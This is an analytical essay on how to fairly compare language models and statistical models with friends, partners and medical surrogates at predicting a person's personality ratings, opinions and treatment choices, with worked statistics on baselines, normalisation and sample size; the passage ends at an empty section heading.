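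Calling such a result "85 per cent accurate" is misleading, because most readers will think that 85 answers in 100 were right, when about 69 were. The figure also doesn't show how well a predictor can do without knowing anything about the target. In the revised version of the study, which scores 150 of the survey's items, always giving the most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time. Self-consistency is 79.5 per cent, so the most common answer has a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent. On another set of questions, mostly judgement and decision tasks, Ahn and colleagues found that the item-mean baseline reached 92.6 per cent of people's self-consistency and the language model only 89.0 per cent.

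A more informative figure is the share of the gap between the baseline and the target's self-consistency that the predictor closes. If the most common answer scores 60 per cent and the target's self-consistency is 80 per cent, a model that scores 68 per cent closes 8 of the 20 points, or 40 per cent of the gap. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy beside self-consistency in their main text, which at least lets readers make this calculation themselves, and put accuracy divided by self-consistency in a supplementary table.

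If a researcher divides the model's score by the target's self-consistency, the friend's score should be divided by it too. Suppose the friend is right about 72 of the woman's answers and the model about 68. When normalised, the friend scores 90 per cent and the model 85. But someone who compared the model's normalised 85 with the friend's raw 72 would wrongly conclude that the model had won by 13 points. This mistake is easy to make because published figures for friends and partners are mostly raw. In the study of tastes, people repeated only 53.1 per cent of their own ratings, so the couples' raw score of about 40 per cent becomes roughly 75 per cent when normalised.

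Self-consistency varies with the type of question. Participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated 88 per cent of their answers to yes-or-no survey items, 72 per cent on items with ordered scales, and 57 per cent on individual personality items. A raw accuracy of 50 per cent therefore gives a normalised score of 57 per cent on the yes-or-no items and 88 per cent on the personality items. Self-consistency also depends on the time between the two sessions. People may remember what they said two weeks ago, which raises self-consistency and lowers a predictor's normalised score. Park and colleagues found that consistency over two weeks was higher on 108 of 131 items than estimates from people who answered the same survey at two-year intervals.

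A predictor's hit rate can exceed a person's self-consistency, even though researchers often call self-consistency a ceiling. If a woman says yes to a question on nine days out of ten, at random, her answers on two days will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A friend who always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 110 per cent. The friend does better because he always predicts her usual answer, while her own answer on another day may randomly differ from it.

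Correlations need a different adjustment for the same reason. Spearman's correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the target's and the predictor's consistency, each measured as the correlation between their answers on two occasions. If the target's answers correlate at 0.64 across two occasions, the expected correlation is only 0.8 even for a perfectly consistent predictor who knows everything stable about the target.

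Repeating the questions also shows whether a low score reflects a weakness in the model. If all of a person's deviations from the item means were random, nobody could predict them. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61 per cent of the variation in these deviations was stable over about four weeks, on a set of 49 survey and decision items, so a friend or a model could in principle predict much of it.

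### Baselines for a fair comparison

A model's score means little without simpler predictors to compare it with. Random guessing is the weakest of these, and almost any sensible method beats it.

For hit rates, the most common answer to an item is a better baseline than the item mean, because a mean of 3.4 matches nobody's answer unless the researcher rounds it. The item mean works as a baseline for squared error and for correlation across items.

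The researcher should calculate both baselines from other people's answers. Otherwise, in a study of 20 people, the target's own answer would make up a twentieth of the item mean used to predict it. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by splitting participants into five groups and predicting each group's answers from those of the other four. They also reviewed 52 studies that used language models to stand in for people. Only six compared predictions with each person's answers across several questions, and none of those reported an item-mean baseline.

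A comparison with friends should include the item-mean baseline, even though neither the friend nor the model has seen how other people answered the questions. If nobody has asked the questions before, a researcher can't calculate the item means in advance, so a model that guesses them correctly is useful for forecasting public opinion. But those guesses don't show that the model can distinguish the target from other people.

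A simple statistical model shows how well age, sex, education and party predict a person's answers without a language model. It could be a table of the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, or a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an answer. In Park and colleagues' data, a statistical model given five demographic facts was right about 62 per cent of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the most common answer.

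Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, show how much this baseline can change the conclusion. They gave four language models people's demographic details and asked them to predict individual answers to two surveys. On American social attitudes, the models at best tied with the lookup table and did worse than the statistical models. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were between 11 and 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap. The language models also did worse when scored on their stated probabilities, because they gave people's real answers lower probabilities than the baseline did. The models were given only demographic details, so the results don't rule out better performance with richer information.

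The last comparison is between the model and the acquaintance, using the same items, targets and measure. It also helps to collect the acquaintance's own answers, which show how many items they would have got right by projection alone, that is, by assuming the target shares their opinions.

### Why the number of people matters most

Suppose eight couples take part and the target in each couple answers 50 items, for a total of 400 answers. The model is right and the partner wrong on 72 answers, and the partner is right and the model wrong on 48. On the other 280, both are right or both are wrong. The model is ahead by 24 answers, or 6 percentage points. If the 400 answers were independent, two equally good predictors would differ by at least this much about three times in 100.

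But the answers aren't independent. An attentive partner will do well on many of the 50 items, and the model will do badly on many of them if the target has unusual views. The researcher should therefore calculate the model's lead over the partner for each couple and treat the couples as the sample. Suppose the leads, in percentage points, are 20, 14, −10, 24, 4, −14, 16 and −6. The average is still 6, but the couples vary widely, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

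A paired t-test compares the average difference with its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary from one sample of couples to another:

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of couples)

Here the standard error is 14.6 ÷ √8, or about 5.2, and t is about 1.2. With eight couples, t would have to exceed about 2.4 to meet the usual standard of evidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 18 points, so the partners could easily be the better predictors in general.

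More questions would barely help, because they would measure each couple's difference more precisely but the couples would still differ from one another. In this example, even an unlimited number of questions would only reduce the standard error from 5.2 to about 4.4, while fifty couples answering the original 50 items would reduce it to about 2.1. Running the model repeatedly doesn't add people either. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based model twice, it gave the same answer to 96 per cent of the survey items.

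Some people are easier to predict than others. Pairing, which compares the model and the partner on the same target, removes much of that variation. Park and colleagues tested three ways of informing the model about a person before it predicted their personality scores. They found no significant difference when they treated the results as coming from separate groups of people, but one method was clearly better than the other two when they compared the methods within each person.

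A researcher can use a bootstrap to avoid relying on the assumptions of a t-test. The researcher draws eight couples at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results give a confidence interval. Each couple's answers must stay together in the draws, or the researcher will again be wrongly treating the 400 answers as independent. The researcher should also resample the questions if the result is meant to generalise to other questions as well as other people.

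By this standard, the Facebook study's 12,163 guesses count as a sample of 900 people, which is still large. Every's trial of GPT-4 against a writer's girlfriend can show which of them did better on his questionnaire, but because he was the only subject, it can't show how much the result would vary from person to person.

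## Models against friends and partners on personality and opinion questions

In 2015, several years before ChatGPT, it became popular to claim that a computer can know someone better than their friends do. Most of the evidence for this claim still comes from personality questionnaires.

### Facebook Likes against friends and relatives

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used a statistical model, not a language model. The study's 86,220 volunteers had answered a 100-item questionnaire about the Big Five personality traits through a Facebook application called myPersonality. They also gave the researchers access to their Likes, the articles, films, artists and other things they had endorsed by clicking a button. The model learned which Likes tended to go with which personality scores. For instance, people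 who liked Salvador Dalí or meditation tended to score high on openness. The model then estimated a person's scores from their Likes.

The human judges were friends and relatives whom the volunteers had invited to describe them. According to *Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends* (2015), a University of Cambridge press release, 17,622 volunteers had one judge each and another 14,410 had two. The judges gave their own view of the volunteer and did not try to predict the volunteer's answers.

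The computer's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, while the friends' ratings correlated with those scores at 0.49. These are correlations across people, so the computer was somewhat better than the friends at telling more outgoing volunteers from less outgoing ones, for example.

According to the press release, the computer needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 to be more accurate than a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. Facebook users had about 227 Likes on average at the time, which was enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse. The researchers compared the computer with the volunteers' own friends and relatives as a whole, but they took the accuracy figures for each kind of relationship, including the spouses in the famous claim, from a meta-analysis of earlier studies.

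The friends' shorter questionnaire may also have put them at a disadvantage. Parker (2015) reports in *Michal Kosinski* that the volunteers answered 100 items about themselves, while their friends answered only 10 about them. Ten items leave about two for each trait, and a score from two answers contains more random error than a score from 20. Random error lowers a correlation, and Spearman's correction estimates by how much. Suppose the friends' short ratings had a consistency of 0.7, and a longer form would have raised it to 0.9. Their correlation with the volunteers' scores would then rise from 0.49 to 0.49 × √(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.56, which is what the computer achieved. Both consistency values are invented but plausible. The shorter form could explain much of the gap between the friends and the computer, unless the published figures already allow for it.

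Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers, said the computer did better because it could retain and analyse large amounts of information, while people tend to give too much weight to one or two examples. That may be part of the reason, but the computer had also learned from thousands of completed questionnaires how people with particular Likes describe themselves, and friends have no comparable training.

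The psychologist Ryne Sherman, who reviewed the study before publication, thought the press coverage had oversold it. In *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* (2018), he converted the correlations into rates of correct guesses. If someone rates herself above the median on a trait, her friends would guess this correctly 74.5 per cent of the time and the computer 78 per cent. These percentages match a common shortcut, which adds half the correlation to 50 per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the exact formula, ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, gives 66 per cent for the friends and 69 per cent for the computer. By either method, the computer would be right about three more times in every hundred.

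Sherman also pointed out that the friends' ratings and the computer's estimates contained different information. The friends' ratings still correlated with the volunteers' own at about 0.4 after the researchers controlled for the computer's estimates, and the computer's estimates did the same after they controlled for the friends' ratings. Using both would therefore give a better prediction than using either alone.

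Sherman's last objection is that the computer was linking one set of the volunteers' statements about themselves to another, whereas the friends had to rely on what they had seen and heard. People present themselves when they Like something on Facebook, just as they do when they fill in a personality questionnaire. He noted that the Likes were only weakly related to how other people saw the volunteers. This objection applies at least as strongly to language models that read someone's diary.

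### GPT-4 against Facebook friends

Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz of Columbia University later used data from the same Facebook application to compare language models directly with friends in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. They selected 1,000 users who had taken the 100-item questionnaire. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each user's 200 most recent status updates, which averaged 17 words each, and asked the models to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. Neither model was specially trained for the task. For 68 of the users, the researchers also had ratings from Facebook friends on a 10-item questionnaire.

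| Ratings compared | People | Average correlation | Range across the five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the user | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 and the user | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Friend and the user | 68 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| GPT-4 and the friend | 68 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 and the friend | 68 | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |

Peters and Matz call this analysis preliminary, but conclude from it that the models were as accurate as the human observers. A sample of 68 people is small for that conclusion. In a sample that size, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.51. Averaging five traits narrows the interval somewhat, but the friends could still have been clearly better or clearly worse than GPT-4.

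The 2015 study suggests that Facebook friends usually do better than GPT-4 did. It used a sample hundreds of times larger, in which friends also rated myPersonality users on 10 items, and their ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.49. If 0.49 is closer to the true figure for Facebook friends, the 68 users happened to have friends who knew them unusually badly, and GPT-4's correlation of 0.31 was well below that of an ordinary friend.

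On conscientiousness, the models' ratings agreed more closely with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own. Both sets of ratings may have reflected something the users overlooked or preferred not to report, such as a habit of complaining about missed deadlines. They may also have relied on the same mistaken idea of what a conscientious person writes on Facebook. The scoring treats the users' own answers as correct in both cases, which makes it harder to say whether the models or the friends judged better.

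Later models did no better with similar material. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, researchers gave two years of Facebook posts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even after the researchers averaged the two models' ratings over both years and corrected for measurement error in the users' own scores, the correlations between the ratings and those scores ranged only from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Stronger models have since been released and might infer more from the same posts, but people choose what to put on Facebook, and some of what a friend knows won't be there.

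### GPT-4 against one girlfriend

Dan Shipper gave GPT-4 much more private material in his 2023 trial for Every, a business and technology publication. He first asked the model to profile his personality from his Twitter posts. He thought the profile was perceptive but entirely complimentary, and it left out his fears and struggles because he doesn't tweet about them. He then had GPT-4 write a second profile by condensing seven other texts, including a summary of a therapy session, some of his notes and a document about his life goals.

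Shipper put a profile into GPT-4's system message, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. He told it to take a personality test as if it were him, and asked his girlfriend, Julia, to predict his answers to the same test. He measured how far their predictions and random guesses were from his real answers. GPT-4 came closest, Julia was second and random guessing came last.

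Unlike the friends in the Facebook studies, Julia was trying to predict Shipper's answers, so she and the model were doing the same task. But they had very different information. Julia had to work from memory, while the model could read what Shipper had written about himself in private. A therapy summary may contain sentences that nearly answer a personality item, such as a remark about worrying too much. Shipper also built several profiles, so the model may have had more than one attempt, and comparing the best of these with Julia's only try would favour the model.

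Random guessing was the only other baseline. A predictor that gave the average answer to each item might also have beaten Julia, in which case GPT-4's advantage could have come largely from matching how people usually answer personality tests.

One good counterexample would be enough to disprove the claim that no computer could ever predict a person's answers better than their partner can. Shipper's trial is a plausible counterexample, though a careful version would use a long questionnaire, so that a few lucky guesses couldn't decide the result, and would fix the model's instructions before anyone saw the scores. Shipper was also an unusual subject, a professional writer with years of notes and journals to give the model, far more than most people could provide.

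### Streams of thought and video diaries

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study of what models can learn from a person's own words. It led to new headlines about AI outdoing friends and family. The researchers collected recordings from more than 160 people in two groups. One group spoke aloud about whatever was on their minds, and the other kept short daily video diaries. The researchers gave these accounts to seven commercial language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the models' Big Five scores with the speakers' own.

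"Zero-shot" in the title means that the researchers did not train the models on other people's recordings and scores. The 2015 study used tens of thousands of completed questionnaires to train its computer model to infer personality from Likes, whereas these models relied on what they had already learned about language and personality. The models' scores agreed with the speakers' self-ratings far better than scores from older text-analysis methods did. They were also related to the speakers' everyday behaviour, emotions and stress, and to whether the speakers had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment.

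The University of Michigan announced that AI could predict personality as accurately as "those closest to you", or more so. Later in the announcement, the university acknowledges that the study did not test the models against the judgments of friends or family. Nobody who knew the speakers had rated them. Wright and colleagues instead compared the models' accuracy with established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and the ratings friends and relatives gave them in earlier studies.

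Borrowing a benchmark is reasonable when no better comparison is available, but the result depends heavily on which benchmark researchers choose. A model might well beat the average friend in the older meta-analysis but lose to the acquaintances in Zola and colleagues' online sample. People who agree to keep a daily diary may also be easier to judge than most, for both friends and models.

The tasks also differed. According to the university, the researchers asked the models to answer the questions as each speaker would, whereas acquaintances in most studies of self-other agreement give their own view of the person. Acquaintances might do considerably better if asked to predict the person's answers.

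The scores that agreed best with the speakers' own were averages across all seven models. Averaging helps because one model's mistakes partly cancel another's. If k judges each correlate with the self-rating at r and with one another at c, and their ratings are equally spread out, then

correlation of the average = r × √[k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c)]

If seven models each correlate with the self-rating at 0.40 and with one another at 0.8, their averaged prediction correlates with the self-rating at about 0.44. If they correlate with one another at only 0.5, that figure rises to about 0.53. The gain is smaller when the models are similar because they tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging the two models that read Facebook posts brought only a slight improvement.

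The same formula applies to people. If three friends' ratings each correlate with the self-rating at 0.40, and with one another at 0.40, their average would correlate with the self-rating at about 0.52. Averaging probably helps friends more than computers, because friends know the person from different parts of life, and Youyou and colleagues found that friends' ratings agreed with one another less than the computer models' predictions did. The usual figures for friends describe one friend's ratings, so if researchers average seven models, it would be fairer to compare them with several friends.

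In another diary study, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models rated people's psychiatric symptoms, rather than their personality, from a few minutes of recorded speech. The ratings correlated with the people's own reports at 0.42 on average. The researchers described this as equal to the judgment of close friends, family and skilled clinicians, because earlier meta-analyses had found correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 for such observers. Here, too, the observers had judged other people, so the comparison can't show whether the model or a friend would have come closer to the self-reports of any of the people who kept these diaries.

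Models don't always get this much from a person's words. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, researchers gave 518 interviews to GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked it to estimate the speakers' Big Five scores. The highest correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness. For extraversion it was slightly negative (−0.09), although that trait is usually among the easiest for an outsider to judge. Telling the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

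The models in Wright and colleagues' study may have been more capable, or their instructions better. The interviews may also have given people less chance to reveal themselves than a diary does. Because all of these differed between the two studies, it isn't clear which mattered. The finding that "AI" matches a friend's judgment may hold for only some combinations of model, instructions and text.

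### Political, moral and factual opinions

There appears to be no sizeable study in which friends or partners and a language model predict the same person's answers to questions about politics, morality or disputed facts. Researchers who test models on opinion surveys use other comparisons, such as how consistently each person answers the same questions two weeks apart, which Park and colleagues used. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scores the probabilities that models give to each survey answer. It compares these predictions with the answers of other respondents and with a regression that uses the same facts about the person.

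This is probably an accident of how the two fields developed. Personality psychologists have long collected ratings from people's friends, so they already had a human benchmark when language models arrived. Opinion researchers usually survey one person at a time and have no reason to contact that person's partner or best friend.

In the study of Facebook Likes, Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's personality scores predicted various facts about the volunteers, including their political attitudes, better than the friends' ratings did. But the friends had been asked only about the volunteers' personalities, not their politics. A friend who knows that someone votes Republican can't express this by rating how talkative or tidy he is. Likes, however, may include politicians and campaign groups, so the computer's personality scores could have reflected political information.

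A small 2025 experiment inspired by the board game Dixit included some statements closer to opinions. The experimenter, who was the only target, gave a model three facts about themselves and asked it which of 19 further statements were true. Some statements were about past events, such as getting lost in a cornfield at age three, and others were about preferences or beliefs. Other people guessed too, though there is no sign that they were the experimenter's friends. The model did worst on past events and better on preferences and beliefs.

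The model's most impressive answer concerned the statement that people should plan their travel in advance. Many people would agree with this, but the experimenter didn't. The model predicted this more than 80 per cent of the time, against about 40 per cent for the human guessers. It may have learned something about the experimenter from the three facts, since always giving the popular answer would have got this one wrong. However, the experimenter had included the statement because it was false for them and true for many others. The model could also have got it right by inferring that the test was designed this way, without knowing anything about the person. The experimenter noticed that the model's accuracy improved when they explained the purpose of the experiment, which fits this second explanation.

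Without a direct test, models and friends can only be compared using figures from separate studies. In the Facebook study of political attitudes, friends in a typical pair guessed 74 per cent of answers correctly on questions that divided people evenly. Park and colleagues' models, which were given a two-hour interview with each person, matched about 69 per cent of answers on the General Social Survey. The Facebook questions were adapted from that survey, but the five-point difference does not establish that friends predict better.

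The five-point gap could easily disappear or reverse if the friends and the models answered the same questions about the same people. The Facebook questions all had two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half right. Many questions in the full survey have more options, which makes an exact match harder. The Facebook users could also skip a question when they didn't know the friend well enough, while the models had to answer everything. The studies took place more than a decade apart, with different people.

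The winner of such a test is hard to guess, because each side could get many answers right without knowing much about the particular person. Models can predict what people in general think fairly well. Across 133 items from a group of behavioural studies, Ahn and colleagues found that a model's average predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.77. That might be enough for a model to win on a survey where most people give the same answers. Friends and partners can project their own opinions, so a partner might win on issues where the couple agrees but the country is divided.

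Questions on which the target disagrees with both most people and the partner would be more revealing, because guessing the majority's answer or the partner's own answer would fail there.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose the model's true lead over partners is five percentage points, and the lead varies from couple to couple with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, as in the earlier example with eight couples. The number of couples needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lead, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

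(2.8 × 14.6 ÷ 5)² ≈ 67

where 2.8 is the sum of two values from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance. Detecting a lead of only two points would take more than 400 couples. That is still fewer than half the number of people Park and colleagues interviewed for two hours each, and the partners would only have to fill in a questionnaire.

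## Models against relatives on medical treatment choices

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports that surrogates are involved in more than three-quarters of end-of-life situations, and that most are spouses or close family. Their task, which ethicists call substituted judgment, is to choose what the patient would have chosen. Hospitals therefore already rely on surrogates to predict patients' answers, and a wrong prediction can lead to treatment the patient would have refused, or to a death the patient would have wanted doctors to prevent. This gave researchers a reason to measure relatives' accuracy long before language models existed, which is why medicine now has the most direct comparisons between models and relatives.

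The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's choice from similar people's survey answers. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, partly because critics objected that group statistics don't respect the patient as an individual. The obvious benchmark for either system is the relative who would otherwise decide.

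### A model trained on medical dilemmas

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues published a comparison of this kind with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. Each patient answered a series of medical dilemmas, and the researchers trained a model on those answers. The model then predicted the patient's treatment choices. The surrogates also predicted them, both with and without the model's output.

In a dilemma, a person has to give up one thing they value for another. For example, a woman might have to choose between six more months of life in a nursing home and a shorter life in her own house. If she chooses her house, but would accept the nursing home if it gave her three more years, a model can infer roughly how much extra life would make up for her loss of independence. It can then apply that trade-off to a dilemma she hasn't seen, such as whether to accept an operation that would probably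 leave her unable to live alone.

The medical school of the National University of Singapore is developing a predictor on the same principle. Its *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that uses scenarios to learn how a person's priorities, such as comfort, independence and not burdening others, change with the circumstances. A simple list of values would miss these changes. Most people would say they value both a long life and an independent one, but a list wouldn't show which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

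Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that models can predict people's preferences better from their choices than from their descriptions. In an economics experiment, Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that as few as two of a person's choices were as useful for predicting their preferences as a prompt they wrote describing those preferences. Much of the difference arose because people had trouble putting their preferences into words.

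Thiha and colleagues' model did much better than the surrogates. The published percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 60, which would mean five choices for each pair.

| Predictor | Correct | Out of 60 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 81.7% | 49 | 70% to 89% |
| Surrogates, unassisted | 55.0% | 33 | 42% to 67% |
| Surrogates shown the model's output | 61.7% | 37 | 49% to 73% |

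These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 60 choices, rather than the 12 pairs, as the sample. The model's lead over unassisted surrogates averaged 26.7 percentage points. If the model and the surrogate made their mistakes independently, chance alone would make the lead vary between pairs with a standard deviation of about 28 points, because there were only five choices per pair. The 95 per cent interval for the average lead would then run from about 9 to 45 points. The interval would be wider if the pairs also differed in other ways, and it would include zero if the standard deviation exceeded 42 points.

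The model was probably the better predictor for people and dilemmas like these, but its true lead could be modest or very large. If all 12 patients faced the same five test dilemmas, the result is even less certain, because the surrogates might have done better on a different five.

The surrogates also scored unusually low, 13 points below the 68 per cent average in the older review of surrogates. At that average, they would have got about 41 choices right, and the model would have led by eight answers instead of 16. These surrogates may have known the patients less well than most surrogates do, or they may have been unlucky. The questions could also have been harder than those in older studies, because a good dilemma divides people, so surrogates can't do well by guessing the most popular answer.

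### Why the model's help made so little difference

Surrogates who saw the model's output got only four more answers right. Copying the model every time would have gained them 16. Switching to the model's answer in a random quarter of their disagreements with it would also have gained them four on average, so they seem to have largely kept to their own judgment.

If each choice had two options and the model and the surrogates erred independently, they would have disagreed on about 28 of the 60 choices, with the model right on 22 and the surrogates on six. A surrogate who knew this would nearly always have deferred to the model. But the surrogates in the study had no obvious way to know it, and may have found it hard to believe that a program could predict a husband's or mother's choices better than they could.

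In Meier and colleagues' survey of Swiss couples aged 50 and over, more than 80 per cent of the 667 respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment "rather" or "very" well. These respondents were somewhat more accurate than those who admitted they didn't know their partner's wishes well, getting about half a question more right out of three. But many confident respondents were wrong, and people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to change it. Ellis and Huang's participants also misjudged which method predicted their preferences better, and often chose the less accurate one.

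The small gain may be due to chance. If the same surrogates answered the same questions both times, the evidence of improvement would be strongest if they changed only four answers, all from wrong to right. Even then, four changes would all go in the same direction, for better or worse, one time in eight by chance. A larger study could also tell surrogates how accurate the model had been on earlier questions, to find out whether they ignored it because they distrusted it or because they had good reasons to disagree.

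### Resuscitation preferences in Switzerland

A much larger comparison used statistical models, not language models. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues tried to predict whether 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographics, a second used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more personal information about the participants' preferences.

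When the researchers tested the models on participants left out of the training data, all three did better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. The simplest model would give the same prediction for any two people with the same demographic details, but *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), a summary by the Technical University of Munich, calls the system artificial intelligence, which may lead readers to imagine something like ChatGPT.

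The published summary gives no score for the partners, so it is less clear how badly they did. Meier and colleagues studied couples in the same Swiss survey, using the only wave that asked people about their partner's wishes. They found that 27.3 per cent of respondents were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation. Others ticked "I have no idea", so well under 72.7 per cent were right.

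On average, respondents were right about 1.9 of three medical questions, which concerned resuscitation, life-prolonging treatment and a state of reduced awareness to relieve severe symptoms. Since 81.3 per cent were right about life-prolonging treatment, an average of about 54 per cent must have been right about the other two, so the figure for resuscitation was probably around 55 per cent.

If 55 per cent were right and 27.3 per cent were wrong, the partners who gave an answer were right about 67 per cent of the time, only a few points less than the best model. Much of the models' lead could then have come from partners who said they didn't know. A surrogate has to decide anyway, so there is a case for counting "no idea" as a failure. But to test whether the models predict better, a researcher would have to make the partners guess.

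The models were also only modestly more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3 per cent of people wanted resuscitation. In other samples from the same survey, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* found that 65.2 per cent did, and *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* found 58.6 per cent. Predicting "yes" for everybody would therefore be right about 59 to 65 per cent of the time, and the best model was roughly 5 to 12 points more accurate.

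Partners can predict less accurately than a rule that assumes everyone wants what most people want. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 94.6 per cent of people wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain their mental capacity, but only 81.3 per cent of partners predicted the answer correctly. Even among partners who gave an answer, about 91 per cent were right, so they would have done better by following the rule. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaires together, which would make the partners look more accurate than they were.

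The survey answers also may not reflect what people really want. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents knew that a 70-year-old resuscitated outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive to be discharged. People who knew this were 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation, after the researchers allowed for differences in health and background. A model could therefore correctly predict that a man would choose resuscitation on a survey, even if he would have refused it after a doctor explained his chances.

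### GPT-4 and patients who don't exist

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how many of a patient's answers GPT-4 needed to predict that patient's other treatment choices (*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, *Value in Health*, 2026). Each question offered two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on the patient's health, and cost. The researchers showed GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 of these questions and asked it to predict the answers to 20 others.

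GPT-4 was right 70.5 per cent of the time when every patient's examples came from the same 28 questions, and 69.9 per cent when the researchers picked the examples at random. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five example answers, barely better than chance, to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments were very different, presumably because those choices were easier for the patients too.

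The researchers generated the 50 synthetic patients from real cancer patients' answers, so there were no relatives who could have made the same predictions. Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but the surrogates in earlier studies had answered different questions about real people. It is therefore unclear whether a relative would have scored, say, 60 or 80 per cent on these treatment choices.

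The artificial answers also make it hard to tell how much GPT-4 learned about individuals. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up project on kidney transplants, notes that the earlier accuracy of about 70 per cent came from "homogeneous preference data", meaning that the patients had similar preferences. GPT-4 could have reached that accuracy by learning how patients in general weigh survival against cost. The follow-up therefore uses synthetic patients whose preferences differ.

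Randomness in the artificial answers limits what any predictor could achieve. Researchers often generate such answers with a logit model, which gives each treatment a value and lets chance affect the choice:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

If A is worth one unit more than B, the patient chooses A 73 per cent of the time. Someone who knew the patient's preferences perfectly would always predict A and still be wrong on 27 per cent of such questions. Without knowing the highest accuracy possible on the cancer questions, we can't tell whether 70 per cent is close to it or far below it.

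### The ACPAgent workshops

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) reports four workshops in which 15 real people tried ACPAgent, a prototype built on GPT-4o, but nobody who knew them made predictions. The participants were aged 40 or over, and most had seen serious illness in their family or close friends. They first chose their goals for medical care and the daily activities that mattered most to them. They also rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and how much expense they would accept to live longer.

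Participants then read five scenarios and decided whether they would want resuscitation in each. In the first, they had a treatable illness such as an infection. In later ones, they had incurable cancer, were bedbound after chemotherapy, or needed costly care in a nursing home. In the last, they had weeks to live and their relatives disagreed about what to do. Participants recorded their decision and reasons before they saw ACPAgent's recommendation and explanation. They then said whether they agreed and could point out anything it had missed. The researchers added this feedback and the participant's current preferences to the prompt for the next scenario, without changing the underlying model.

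ACPAgent matched participants' original decisions in 56 of 75 cases, or 75 per cent. Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 cases, or 86.7 per cent, and NUS Medicine repeats this figure as an early result for its own project. The higher figure is the share of cases in which participants accepted the recommendation after reading the argument for it, including nine in which they had already chosen the opposite.

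Simple rules would have done nearly as well. Choosing the most common answer to each scenario matches 53 of the 75 decisions, or about 49 if each participant's own answer is excluded from the count. Predicting that participants would repeat their previous decision doesn't work for the first scenario, but on the other four it is right 43 times out of 60, compared with 44 for ACPAgent. With so few participants, even a better model might not have clearly beaten these rules, but there is little sign that the detailed preferences and feedback helped ACPAgent predict people's choices.

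ACPAgent's recommendation differed from the participant's decision 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participant changed their mind to agree with it. Sim and colleagues think its detailed reasoning influenced these participants. Thiha and colleagues' surrogates seem to have been much harder to persuade, although they were predicting someone else's choices, and the two studies differed in many other ways. If a model can change a patient's mind, a researcher has to record the patient's choice before the patient sees the model's recommendation. Otherwise, the model's apparent accuracy will partly reflect its influence on the patient.

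Six of the 15 people Sim and colleagues recruited could not name anyone they would trust to make decisions for them, so a relative's accuracy would not matter in their case. Another participant knew his dying mother wanted a quiet death, but he panicked and told the doctor something else. He would have scored as accurate on a test in which relatives calmly predict answers on a form.

### How far the results apply to opinions

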